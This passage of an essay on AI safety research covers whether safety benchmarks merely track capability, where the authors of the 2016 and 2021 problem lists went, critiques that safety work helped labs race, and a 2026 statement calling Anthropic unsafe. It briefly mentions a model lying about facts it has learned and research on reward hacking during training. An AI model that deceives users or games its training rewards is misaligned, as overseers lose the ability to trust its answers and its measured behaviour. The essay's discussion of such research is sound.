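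A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary the researchers posted online, objected that the correlations describe past models more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, but developers have also given them more safety training. If developers began removing dangerous biology knowledge from their strongest models, the −87.5% in the table could turn positive even if the test stayed the same. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't reveal causes and might not persist, but defended them as a practical first step towards learning which problems will remain as models grow.

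Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give readers good reason for caution in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They measured how often models correctly recognise harmless behaviour by an AI agent, and the correlation between this measure and a general knowledge test was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. They also found that a program that labels every record "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the same benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

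A high correlation doesn't prove that a problem will solve itself, either. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but a model can still lie about facts it has learned, and TruthfulQA was not designed to detect that. The correlations do show that researchers can publish many papers under a heading from a problem list, with rising scores, while doing much the same work as other machine learning researchers.

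### Where the authors went

Eight people wrote the 2016 and 2021 lists. Most later gained far more influence over research through their jobs than a paper could give them.

| Author | List | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2016 | OpenAI; co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | 2016 | OpenAI; co-founder of Anthropic and a leader of its interpretability research |
| Paul Christiano | 2016 | OpenAI; founder of the Alignment Research Center; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
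| John Schulman | Both | OpenAI, which he co-founded; Anthropic in 2024; Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Both | Professor at Berkeley; co-founder of Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2021 | Director of the Center for AI Safety; adviser to xAI |
| Nicholas Carlini | 2021 | Google DeepMind; Anthropic from 2025 |

Critics say that safety research helped the companies now racing to build the most powerful AI. Human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into products. OpenAI also received $30 million of the $43.2 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2017, in a single grant, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. A reputation for safety may also have helped these companies recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away.

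Christiano replied to part of this charge in 2023. He argued that research on human feedback had sped up AI only slightly, because companies could have made useful products almost as well by training models to imitate good examples. He also thought that holding the method back would have hidden what models could do and made later progress more sudden. His argument is plausible for human feedback, which several groups were likely to try, but it is a weaker answer to the point about money and staff, because a new company depends heavily on who joins it first.

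Anthropic's leaders defend the company by arguing that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Some research does depend on working at a frontier developer. MacDiarmid and colleagues could study reward hacking in the kind of training Anthropic uses for its products because they worked there.

But companies can also abandon a problem quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but disbanded the team ten months later.

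In November 2026 the dispute set Hendrycks, who helped write one list, against Amodei and Olah, who helped write another. His Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called their company, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while trying to be the first to build it, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also objected that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

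The signatures show how far trust in Anthropic has fallen among some people who share its stated concerns, but not whether AI would be safer if the company had never existed. That depends on what OpenAI, Google and others would have done with the same researchers and less competition. Some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so even people who agreed on the charge may want Anthropic to respond in opposite ways.
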